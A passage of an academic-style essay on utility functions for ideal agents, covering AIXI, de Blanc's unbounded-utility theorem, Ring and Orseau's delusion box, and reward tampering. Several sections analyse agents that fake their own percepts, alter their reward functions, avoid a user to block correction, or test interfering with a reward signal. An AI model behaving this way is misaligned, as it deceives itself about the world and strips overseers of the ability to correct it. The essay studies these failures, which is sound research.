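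Clara and Dev both satisfy all four axioms. Dev would violate independence if he preferred pill B to pill A but also preferred a coin toss for pill A to a coin toss for pill B. But the axioms allow both his ranking of the pills and Clara's. If a theorist lists only sequences of percepts as outcomes, the theorem will produce a perception-based utility function, but only because the theorist excluded all other outcomes. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has a reason to accept the maximisation claim as a norm, but not to accept or reject the domain claim.

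### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has a perception-based utility function and is provably optimal, which a defender of the domain claim might cite as support. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this means that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior, though other agents can do better in some environments. This kind of optimality is close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. It also gives no special support to reward, because Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI is optimal in the same sense for any continuous utility function over histories.

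Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A Pareto optimal agent can still do badly in the environment we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

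Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well as yours in every environment and better in at least one. At some point the two policies must act differently. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as yours does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. This is true even if your policy is to do nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

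The remaining argument that AIXI is optimal rests on its average reward, which depends on the prior. The prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little for an agent that only predicts, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit holds for AIXI.

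Their main example is a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose an agent can sit still for an average reward of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prior assigns a probability of about 99% to a world that behaves normally while the agent sits still, but gives no reward ever again once it does anything else. The expected average reward for moving is then at most about 0.01, even if moving would bring the maximum reward in every other world, so the agent sits still. The agent in the first section could lower its estimate of the danger after it tried the perilous action and got a reward. This agent never discovers its error, because while it sits still it receives the same percepts whether or not moving would end its rewards, and the probability stays at about 99%.

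A similar prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, as long as that policy's expected reward isn't too close to zero. For instance, AIXI could predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it is measured with a different prior from AIXI's own. With a suitable prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

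Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples are unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose such a strange prior. However, no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation between the chosen machine and some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because the reference machine still has to be chosen.

Extra exploration can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores enough to correct every false fear will also test some true ones. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that takes actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. These difficulties would affect a world-based agent just as much,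 since a dogmatic prior could also give false fears to an agent that cared about its friends.

### An egoist about to be copied

Wei Dai suggested in *Where do selfish values come from?* that human selfishness might be a perception-based utility function. Most people seem to care more about themselves than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. A perception-based function doesn't need one, because a person feels only her own pleasures and pains.

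He considered two alternatives. An agent could have a fixed world-based utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent, though he thought humans could not have one at birth. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who had not made the same observation.

When a reader asked for a clear objection to the perception-based account, Wei Dai described an egoist who is about to be copied. Suppose a machine will turn Nora into two people who both remember being her. One of them, the chooser, will then choose between giving herself 1 unit of pleasure and giving the other 2. Before the copying, Nora thinks she is equally likely to become either person.

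| | Chooser keeps 1 | Chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Nora before copying | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Value to the chooser afterwards | 1 | 0 |

Nora hopes the chooser will give, but the chooser will keep. If Nora foresees this, she should be willing to sacrifice some pleasure to prevent it. For example, if a treatment would make the chooser generous but reduce each copy's pleasure by 0.3, Nora should accept it, because her expected pleasure would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Wei Dai concluded that an egoist in her position would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent.

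Nora before copying and the chooser afterwards both satisfy all four axioms. They disagree because Nora uses "my percepts" to mean what both copies will perceive, while the chooser uses it to mean only one copy's percepts. An agent that valued pleasure equally in both copies would prefer giving at both times and would have no reason to change itself. Perception-based selfishness is therefore a poor ideal if an ideal agent must approve of the choices it will later make.

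Nora could deny that both copies are her future selves. If p is the probability that she will become the chooser, keeping is worth p to her and giving is worth 2(1 − p), so she prefers giving only when p is below 2/3. If she is certain that she will be the chooser and that the other copy will be someone else with her memories, she and the chooser agree. De Blanc's model doesn't determine the right value of p, because it gives each agent a single sequence of percepts. AIXI doesn't determine it either. As commenters pointed out, AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so none of those worlds can contain it or its copies.

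Nora could also accept that both copies are her and change her values. Wei Dai discussed two ways of doing this. Nora could freeze her values before entering the machine, so that the chooser still cares about both copies. If the chooser doesn't freeze her values until after the copying, she will go on caring only about herself. Alternatively, the chooser could decide that her values should not have changed and rewind them to before the copying. But the same reasoning might lead her to rewind them further. If she started life caring about everyone, as in Wei Dai's third design, rewinding to before her first observation would end her selfishness altogether.

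Or Nora could keep her inconsistent values. Wei Dai granted that people might value deciding in a way that isn't too alien to them, even if it is irrational by some standards. Any egoist can give this reply if they don't mind the loss, which for Nora averages half a unit of pleasure.

One commenter doubted that a selfish agent needs a detailed description of itself, since a pointer to "whoever is making this decision" would be enough. The commenter compared the pointer to a number that gives a position in a computer's files, which picks out different data on a different computer. For the same reason, a pointer wouldn't help Nora, because after copying, each copy's pointer would pick out that copy.

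### Whether only pleasure is worth having

A hedonist believes that only pleasure and the absence of pain are worth having for their own sake. This is narrower than the domain claim, which allows an agent to value any percepts. In *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, Kusser and Spohn (1992) reject a tempting argument for hedonism. According to this argument, an agent who maximises expected utility gets money if his utility is money. Otherwise he presumably gets utility, since it would be odd to maximise something one never receives. All he finally receives is how he feels, so utility must be a measure of his feelings.

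This argument assumes that the person who makes the choice must be the one who benefits, but the father who buys life insurance is a counterexample. Kusser and Spohn object that the hedonist's agent has expectations about his future satisfaction but no desires. If the hedonist answers that a desire simply is such an expectation, hedonism becomes true by definition.

They also describe a difficulty with counting pleasure among the consequences of an act. One normally calculates an act's utility by multiplying the utility of each possible effect by its probability, so one must know the probabilities first. But the pleasure an event brings often depends on how much one wanted it. When the Denver Broncos scored the first touchdown in Super Bowl XXII, one viewer exulted and another got nervous because they wanted different teams to win. A pregnancy may make a woman miserable now but happy two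 years later, when she wants a baby. So to calculate how much she should want a pregnancy for the pleasure it will bring, she must already know how much she wants it.

Suppose Leo is considering nursing only for the satisfaction it might bring, which is worth 10 to him. A career that doesn't satisfy him is worth 0. Let x be the strength of his desire to be a nurse, measured on the same scale, and let p(x) be the probability that nursing would satisfy him if he wanted it that much. In this case, Kusser and Spohn's condition for a rational desire becomes

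x = 10 · p(x)

If p(x) is 0.2 when x is below 5 and 0.8 otherwise, the equation has two solutions, x = 2 and x = 8. Suppose a bank job is worth 5 to Leo. He should take it if his desire to be a nurse has strength 2, and become a nurse if that desire has strength 8. In either case, he would be right about his expected satisfaction. If the two probabilities are swapped, as might be right for something that satisfies people only when they don't want it badly, the equation has no solution, because a weak desire would justify a strong one and vice versa.

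Leo could try to adopt the desire with the highest solution, but Kusser and Spohn doubt that people can do this. He probably doesn't know how satisfying nursing would be if he wanted it, and he can't acquire a desire by deciding to. They think the equation is more useful as an account of how desires should change with experience. When someone's love for an activity wears out, her desire for it no longer matches the satisfaction it brings, and she has to find a new balance between the two.

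Kusser and Spohn regard this as a modern version of a criticism Joseph Butler made in 1729. Butler argued that, apart from avoiding pain, a person who loves only herself has nothing to pursue, because happiness consists in getting things one already wants. This is a serious objection to an ideal agent whose only desire is to be happy. It doesn't apply to AIXI or to de Blanc's agent, because their environments respond only to what they do. AIXI gets the same reward for an action however much it wanted that reward, so the model leaves out an ordinary cause of human pleasure, which is getting what one wanted. De Blanc's model leaves it out too.

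### The best program for a limited machine

Even if AIXI were the right ideal for an agent with unlimited computation, it might be useless to an agent with limited computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. They contrast it with *perfect rationality*, which requires the best action at every moment, and *calculative rationality*, which requires only that the agent eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. AIXI is uncomputable, so it doesn't meet even this weaker standard.

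Let f be an *agent function*, which gives an action for every sequence of percepts, and let V(f, **E**) be its average value over a set of environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

where "argmax" means whichever f gives the highest value. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, **E**)

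where M is the machine and l ranges only over programs that M can run. The value of a program depends on what the machine actually does, so it counts the time that the machine spends thinking. Some program must be the best one for a given machine, so this standard never demands the impossible. Like resource-rational analysis, it replaces the search for the best choice with a search for the best way of choosing.

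Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2 on average. The second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the agent must act within 6 seconds, it should use the second rule, because the third won't finish. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the third rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second has a 50% chance and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent does better on average with the second rule, even though the third recommends better actions when it finishes.

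A good program may therefore ignore differences that a perfectly rational agent would notice. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses satisficing, which means accepting whatever is good enough. Someone who will take any hotel room for up to $150 treats a $149 room and a $1 room alike. This would be foolish for an agent that could compare every room instantly, but it may be sensible for a tired traveller.

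Russell and Subramanian define utility over the history of the environment's states, not over percepts. The program works with percepts, while the designer uses the utility function to judge the result. The agent may not even represent that function. So in a theory of limited agents, things other than percepts can matter even though the agents know the world only through percepts.

The theory doesn't make the best program easy to find. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs only for simple tasks such as sorting mail, and they joked that they were not yet ready to announce the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Which program is best also depends on the probabilities the designer gives to each environment, much as AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior.

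### When coming closer to an ideal makes decisions worse

A limited agent might still try to resemble the unlimited one as closely as it can. This assumes that the closer one comes to an ideal, the better, which Daoust (2024) calls the Approximation Thesis in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem in 1956 that casts doubt on this thesis. If something prevents us from meeting one condition for the best outcome, the best remaining option may violate the other conditions as well.

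In Daoust's illustration, welfare is ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are the amounts of three fruits, and limited resources restrict the possible combinations. The highest achievable welfare is about 1.218. Daoust then adds a constraint that prevents one of the conditions for that optimum from being met. The highest achievable welfare falls to about 1.108, and reaching it requires breaking another of the original conditions, even though that one could still be met. This happens because the value of each fruit depends on the amounts of the others.

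In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra give a simpler case. One pill controls a dangerous heart condition, and a second relieves the first pill's side effects. Ideally, a patient should take both. If the pharmacy has run out of the heart pill, taking only the second comes closer to the ideal than taking nothing, but there are no side effects for it to relieve. By contrast, someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should use eye drops even if she can't get ointment for her ankle, because each remedy works without the other. Hammerton and Patra therefore don't reject all reasoning by approximation. They also point out that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem covers only certain mathematical functions.

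AIXI's features resemble the heart patient's pills. The agent in the earlier example sits still for a reward of 0.1 because of its dogmatic prior. If getting up would actually bring 0.9 at every step, an agent with this prior that maximises expected reward perfectly still gets 0.1 forever. One that sometimes acts at random will soon get up, learn that nothing terrible happens, and collect 0.9 at most steps from then on. With this prior, the agent that comes closer to perfect maximisation does worse.

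The same problem can arise when designers choose whether an agent should care about its percepts or about the world. Suppose they want a nursing robot to care about children's health, but they identify the wrong part of its model as "health", so it recognises sick children only 60% of the time. Another robot cares only about getting normal readings from a thermometer that is right 95% of the time. If the robots can only give or withhold medicine, the second will treat the right children more often, even though the first robot's goal looks closer to the ideal. If the second robot can also get normal readings by putting the thermometer in cold water, it may stop treating children altogether.

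## Two theorems tested without the perception assumption

Two well-known results assume that utility depends on percepts. De Blanc proved that an unbounded utility function can leave an agent with no usable expected utilities, and Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argue that many ideal agents would use a delusion box to control what they perceive. De Blanc's conclusion depends on the perception assumption much less than his caveat suggests, but Ring and Orseau's depends on it heavily.

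### Sums that never settle

Suppose an agent considers an endless list of environments. Environment number j has probability 2^(−j), and a certain policy gets utility 4^j in it. The policy's expected utility is

1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 16 + 1/8 × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

which grows without limit. A policy that got twice as much in every environment would also have an infinite expected utility, so the agent couldn't use expected utility to prefer it. Some sums don't even reach infinity. If the utilities were −4, 16, −64, 256 and so on, the running total would go −2, 2, −6, 10 and never approach anything.

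Now suppose that utility cannot exceed 100. The policy gets 4, 16 and 64 in the first three environments and 100 in all the others, which have a total probability of 1/8. Its expected utility is 2 + 4 + 8 + 12.5 = 26.5. The better policy gets 8 and 32 in the first two environments and 100 in all the others. Its expected utility is 37, so the agent can tell which policy is better.

An unbounded utility function doesn't always make expected utility diverge. If environment j gave a utility of 1.5^j, each term of the sum would be three quarters of the one before, and the terms would add up to 3. De Blanc therefore had to prove that, when the prior covers every computable environment, some environments always have utilities large enough to make up for their low probabilities.

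### The proof

The proof concerns an agent that has already taken some actions and received some percepts. It assumes there is a program that reads the start of a percept sequence and, if it stops, returns a lower bound on the utility of the whole sequence. These bounds can be arbitrarily large.

1. *Find a good sequence.* For any target m, a search can find a continuation of the agent's record that guarantees a utility of at least m. The search can't check continuations one after another, because the certifying program might run forever on one of them. Instead, it runs each check for a few steps, then goes round again while adding new ones, so it completes every check that ever finishes.
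2. *Build an environment around it.* This environment replays the agent's record so far and then emits the good sequence, whatever the agent does. It fits all the data, and every policy gets at least m in it.
3. *Find a function that grows fast enough.* Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n computer programs returns when given the input 0, leaving out programs that never stop. For every computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. If it weren't, one could add a constant c to f and get a function that is always greater than B. But one can write a program that works out its own position k in the list and returns f(k) + c. B(k) would then have to be at least f(k) + c, which is a contradiction.
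4. *Use it to set the targets.* For each j, take the program among the first j that returns B(j). Build an environment that runs this program and uses the answer as its target in step 1. Every policy gets a utility of at least B(j) there.
5. *Compare the probabilities.* The prior comes with a computable lower limit on the probability of each environment. Let ε(j) be the smallest of these limits for the environments built from the first j programs. Since 1/ε(j) is a computable function of j, B(j) is at least 1/ε(j) for infinitely many j. For each of those, probability times utility is at least 1.

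A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more cannot converge. If utility is also unbounded below, the sum has infinitely many terms of −1 or less too, and the expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't help the agent, because these environments fit everything it has perceived, so updating on its perceptions can only make them more probable.

Even if we cancel out these environments because they ignore the agent's actions, a comparison of actions 1 and 2 still contains infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones. This is because some computable environments emit the good sequence only if the agent's next action is 1, and others only if it is 2.

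### Where the proof uses percepts

The perception assumption matters at step 2, where the environment produces a high utility just by emitting the right percepts. De Blanc wrote that his theorem would not apply to other utility functions but that the argument might extend to some of them.

The theorem extends to many history-based functions. Consider an agent whose utility is the number of times it presses a lever before its first pause, or 0 if it never pauses. This utility has no upper limit, but a policy of pressing twice and then pausing gets 2 in every environment, because no environment controls the agent's actions. If the policy is instead to read a number from the first percept and press that many times before pausing, an environment can raise the utility without limit by sending larger numbers, and the proof works as before. So the theorem holds for any policy whose utility the environment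 can raise without limit in a way that a program can certify.

For a world-based function, step 2 needs a program that fits the data and contains a world of enormous value. If utility is the number of happy lives, the program has to contain those lives, not just show the agent pictures of a happy crowd.

Kaarel Hänni describes such programs in an unpublished draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*. Each program stores all your observations so far and then simulates one long, happy human life f(m) times, where f(m) is m↑↑↑m in the arrow notation for very large numbers. When m is 3, this is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. But the program only needs to contain m and a rule for computing f, so its length is a constant C plus about log₂ m bits, and its prior probability is about 2^(−C)/m. Since f(m)/m grows without limit, so does the expected number of happy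 lives, even if you never perceive any of them.

The draft assumes that a thousand identical copies of a life are worth a thousand times as much as one, which many people would deny. Hänni suggests that the argument would work for any utility function under which some worlds have provably enormous utility, since a program could search for such a world and then run it. The argument would still have to distinguish the part of the computation that counts as the real world from the workspace where the program searches. Otherwise, a program that simulated miserable people while looking for a happy world would have created misery. De Blanc's version avoids this problem because his agent's utility depends only on what the program outputs.

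Hänni marks the draft as work in progress and lists unsolved problems. One is a possible "leverage penalty", which would lower the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of lives it puts at stake. This could cancel the growth of f, but it would replace the prior that the argument assumes. The draft's central construction is still convincing, and it doesn't depend on what the agent perceives.

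### A disputed counterexample

De Blanc had already proved a simpler version of the theorem, without time steps, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In that model, the agent sends a number to the environment, the environment returns another number, and utility depends on the number returned. A computable utility function then gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

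In a forum debate about that paper, one participant who found the proof too difficult to follow to the end tried to refute it with a counterexample. They chose a list of possible environments and assigned them probabilities that made the sum converge even though utility was unbounded, much as in the toy example with 1.5^j.

Others replied that nobody is free to choose the list. De Blanc's definition requires it to include every computable function that agrees with the agent's finite record. One respondent took an environment from the proposed list and wrote down a second function that matched it on every input tried so far but differed on all the rest. The definition required that function to be on the list too. The participant who had proposed the list conceded.

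The failed counterexample shows how much the theorem depends on its prior. The participant pointed out that the sum could converge if the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses that have nothing in their favor except that they haven't been ruled out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one. De Blanc himself had suggested that perhaps an agent should not consider all computable environments.

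Converting world-based utility into history-based utility, as described earlier, doesn't avoid the problem. The converted function is an average over the worlds that fit each history, and if Hänni is right, that average is already infinite.

### Continuous utility is bounded utility

De Blanc thought a bounded utility function was perhaps the simplest remedy. He also mentioned uncomputable utility functions, such as the length of the shortest program that could produce the agent's percepts. This length has no upper limit, but if program number i has weight 2^(−i), the shortest program for the percepts it produces has a length of only about log₂ i, so the expected utility converges.

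In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to history-based utility. They require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that as a history gets longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations converge to a single value. Events that happen late enough therefore can't make much difference. Under this condition, they show that an optimal policy exists, so this result doesn't depend on the perception assumption.

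Continuity already implies boundedness in their model, because they allow only finitely many actions and percepts. Suppose utilities had no upper bound. Since there are only finitely many possible first steps, the histories that begin with at least one of them must also have utilities with no upper bound. The same must be true of some second step after it, and so on. Following these steps forever gives one infinite history. Continuity requires that the utilities of histories approach the finite utility of this one as they match it for more and more steps. But however many steps they match, some of them have utilities as high as you like, so continuity fails.

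Wyeth and Hutter's agents therefore avoid de Blanc's problem because their utility is bounded, not because of the broader domain. Boundedness alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The earlier agent that always does better by waiting one more step has no best policy, and its utility function is bounded but discontinuous.

De Blanc's model allows infinitely many different percepts. If each percept is a whole number and utility equals the first one, the utility function is continuous and unbounded. But a robot with a digital camera can receive only finitely many different images. Any utility function over its percepts that is computable in de Blanc's sense must be bounded, because his upper and lower estimates converge on the true value, which makes the function continuous, and a continuous function is bounded when there are only finitely many possible percepts. The theorem still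 applies to a function that equals n if a bell first rings at step n and 0 if it never rings, because no program can put an upper limit on the utility until the bell rings.

Limited senses don't protect a world-based agent in the same way. The number of images a camera can take doesn't limit the number of happy lives in one of Hänni's worlds. So for a machine with finite sensors, replacing perception-based utility with world-based utility can create de Blanc's problem.

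The extension of AIXI must also handle hypotheses that stop making predictions. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that the interaction would end made the bold policy worth 2/3 and the cautious policy worth 1, because the agent received no reward after that. Wyeth and Hutter propose that one could instead treat the missing predictions as ignorance and assume the worst continuation the model allows. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The bold policy is then worth 4/3, which makes it better than the cautious one, so the choice between the two interpretations can reverse the agent's decision.

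Wyeth and Hutter suggest in a footnote that a wider class of utility functions may suit human cognition better, but they offer no evidence for this. Their mathematics requires utility functions to be continuous, and human preferences may not be. For example, someone who wants never to drink again, and counts a single lapse as total failure however late it comes, has a discontinuous utility function over an infinite future.

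### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) place the box between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the box's program. The world sends an observation to the box, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the program leaves every observation unchanged.

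They compared four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Yes, to produce those observations sooner |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
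| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't know at first whether there is a box. Let p be the probability it assigns to there being one, and let r be its average reward per step without using the box, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore start using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if it earns 0.5 per step without the box.

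The goal-seeking agent needs less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it could fake success in 3 steps but would need 8 to succeed in reality, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/32 to the box existing.

Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" instead of proofs, and they assume the agent explores enough to become confident that the box exists. But if an agent is certain that it has a box that can produce any percept, the conclusion follows in one step for every perception-based utility function. Let M be the highest utility of any sequence of percepts. The agent can get M by programming the box to produce that sequence, and no other policy can get more. So it will use the box unless the world would give it M anyway. This reasoning assumes only that the world contains the box, which is why the conclusion depends heavily on the perception assumption.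 In the two-pill case, pill B is a crude delusion box.

Adding actions to the utility function isn't enough to change the result. The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents both have utilities that depend on the whole history, but only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. It could program the box to show it random-looking digits, but these would teach it nothing, since it chose the program that produced them. The same digits would be informative if they came from the world. The prediction-seeking agent benefits from the box because it can easily predict digits it chose.

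What happens in the world may still matter to an agent that uses the box. In a second model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only alternative to the reinforcement-learning agent is a simpleton that always gives itself a reward of 0. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets the maximum reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

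### An agent that declines

Hibbard answered Ring and Orseau with two small worlds in which an agent with a model-based utility function doesn't use the box. In the simpler one, a light is set to on or off at random every four steps and doesn't change in between. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the light's next state. It can also override its view of the light and see whatever it chooses.

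If the agent watches the light, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, which averages 0.875. If it overrides its view, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching. An agent whose utility depended on whether the prediction matched what it *saw* could override its view to match every prediction and would average 1. The two agents differ only in whether their utility refers to the light or to their view of it.

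In Hibbard's other world, the agent has to match something it never sees by inferring it from two things it does see. The world departs from its usual pattern at random on one step in a hundred. An agent that stopped looking would miss these departures and slowly lose track.

Both agents decline the box because they need information. Hibbard admits that if the world were deterministic and the agent had learned an accurate model of it, further observations would have no value, and the agent would lose nothing by using the box. World-based utility removes the direct benefit of fooling oneself, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to avoid doing so. Using the box could even have an indirect benefit, for instance if someone promised to cure the agent's friend in return.

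Hibbard proved that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function to benefit from the box, as long as its environment can't read or alter its program and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the change by its current utility function, under which the change is no improvement. His proof doesn't assume model-based utility, so an agent that values only its percepts would also keep its utility function.

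Hibbard (2013) relates this to his own motives in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He says that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife. This is one person's introspection, and many people do become addicted. He also acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

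### Tampering with the reward function

Hibbard gave two example worlds, and later researchers wanted to know exactly which designs remove the incentive to interfere. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information it receives, as the delusion box does. They draw a diagram of what causes what. If no causal path leads from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward, the agent cannot gain by changing the reward function. However, the diagrams cannot show that an incentive is present.

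Everitt and colleagues use the example of a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. They worked out the best policy for each of five agent designs.

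| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a new one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if it would always follow it | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds |
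| Learns from the user what the intended reward function is | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Predicts which reward function the user would have given to an agent that simply went to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

Let R(S; θ) be the reward for state S under reward function θ. The first design maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ), where θₜ is the reward function in force at step t. The next two make a small change to this formula, replacing θₜ with the reward function in force when the agent chooses. The same correction stopped an earlier agent from maximising the output of its own later calculation of utility.

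The agent that avoids the user assigns no value to its percepts. It values rocks in the goal area, and it protects its reward function because a corrected one would make it push diamonds instead. Giving up the perception assumption therefore removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but it can leave an incentive to resist correction. Whether that incentive remains depends on how the agent plans, not on the domain of its utility function.

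These results have conditions of their own. The reward must depend only on the state of the world, which is already a world-based assumption. The reward function must have no direct effect on the world. For example, if other people could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For some designs, the reward function must also give no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real situations won't fully meet these conditions.

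### Learning a goal from rewards

An agent that learns its goal from rewards may pursue the reward signal even if nobody intended that. In the earlier example from a 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues, an agent could show its camera a false number to test whether the signal was what counted.

If an experiment sacrifices little reward, even a small probability of success can make it worthwhile. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by honest work, or 600 in all. It could spend one step interfering with the signal to see whether that raises its reward. If it does, the agent can get 1 at every step, or 1,000 in all. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to work, for 599.4 in all. If the probability of success is 1%, the expected total with the experiment is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 599.4 ≈ 603.4, which is more than 600.

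The calculation assumes that failure loses the agent only one step. If the designers would switch the agent off for trying, the experiment would be worth about 10 and the agent would keep working. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about the agent's power. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, one is that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that can be won. Another concerns the agent's range of actions. An agent limited to a few actions may have no way to interfere, but one with internet access probably has many. In an article for The Decoder, two of the paper's writers concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. That conclusion depends on these assumptions about power at least as much as on what the agent values.

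This argument depends less on the perception assumption than Ring and Orseau's does, because the agent does not know at first whether its goal concerns the world or the signal. But the agent still plans to get whatever its reward data indicate. If the designers could write down a world-based utility function, the agent would have nothing to misinterpret.

Everitt and colleagues' fourth design might avoid this problem because it treats what the user provides as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. In their example, the agent ignores data from a source it knows to be untrustworthy. However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the data relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship in advance, including what the data would look like after tampering. If the designer gets this wrong, Cohen and colleagues' concern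 applies to this design too. They discuss other remedies, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead or imitate people, and have concerns about each of them.

### What the results imply for people and machines

De Blanc's theorem is a problem for expected utility as a norm for human decisions, not a description of how people decide. If it described their behaviour, nobody could prefer tea to coffee, because both choices would have an infinite or undefined expected utility. People don't consider every computable environment, and they often fail to maximise expected utility even in choices between two simple gambles. But someone who believes that every additional happy life adds the same value, and that a rational person should give some probability to every computable hypothesis, cannot also accept expected utility as a guide. The problem is much the same whether she cares about the lives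 or her perception of them, so valuing family and friends for themselves isn't enough to avoid it.

The delusion box argument depends on that difference. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's use of the box to human drug use, and the comparison may fit some people some of the time. But in several of the experience machine studies, most people refused the machine, which is in effect a very good delusion box. The argument's first assumption is false for anyone who refused for their family's sake.

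Machines are different because their designers can choose what the utility function depends on. The argument about the box is a serious warning against building a powerful planner that maximises its own reward signal, because the perception assumption is true of such a machine. It is much weaker evidence about a language model whose habits were shaped by rewards that it never received as input. A designer who avoids the box by making utility depend on the world must still limit that utility, or de Blanc's problem may return in Hänni's form.

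## Using the model to infer what people want

Designers who want a machine to serve people's values must first find out what those values are. Few people could write their values down in full, but their choices offer some evidence of them. Inferring values from choices requires a model of how people choose. A false model can lead to wrong inferences, which can do direct harm because a machine may act on them.

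### Working back from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses. One is to make a robot imitate an expert, and here the inferred reward doesn't have to be the expert's own as long as the imitation is good. The other is to learn what a person values, which makes it important that the inferred reward is really theirs.

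The largest published application may be in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also point out that economists had independently developed very similar methods. One group inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under a high tax on new cars, then predicted their behaviour under a lower tax.

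The most common models assume that people choose the best option or come close to it. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person picks action a with probability

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(b))

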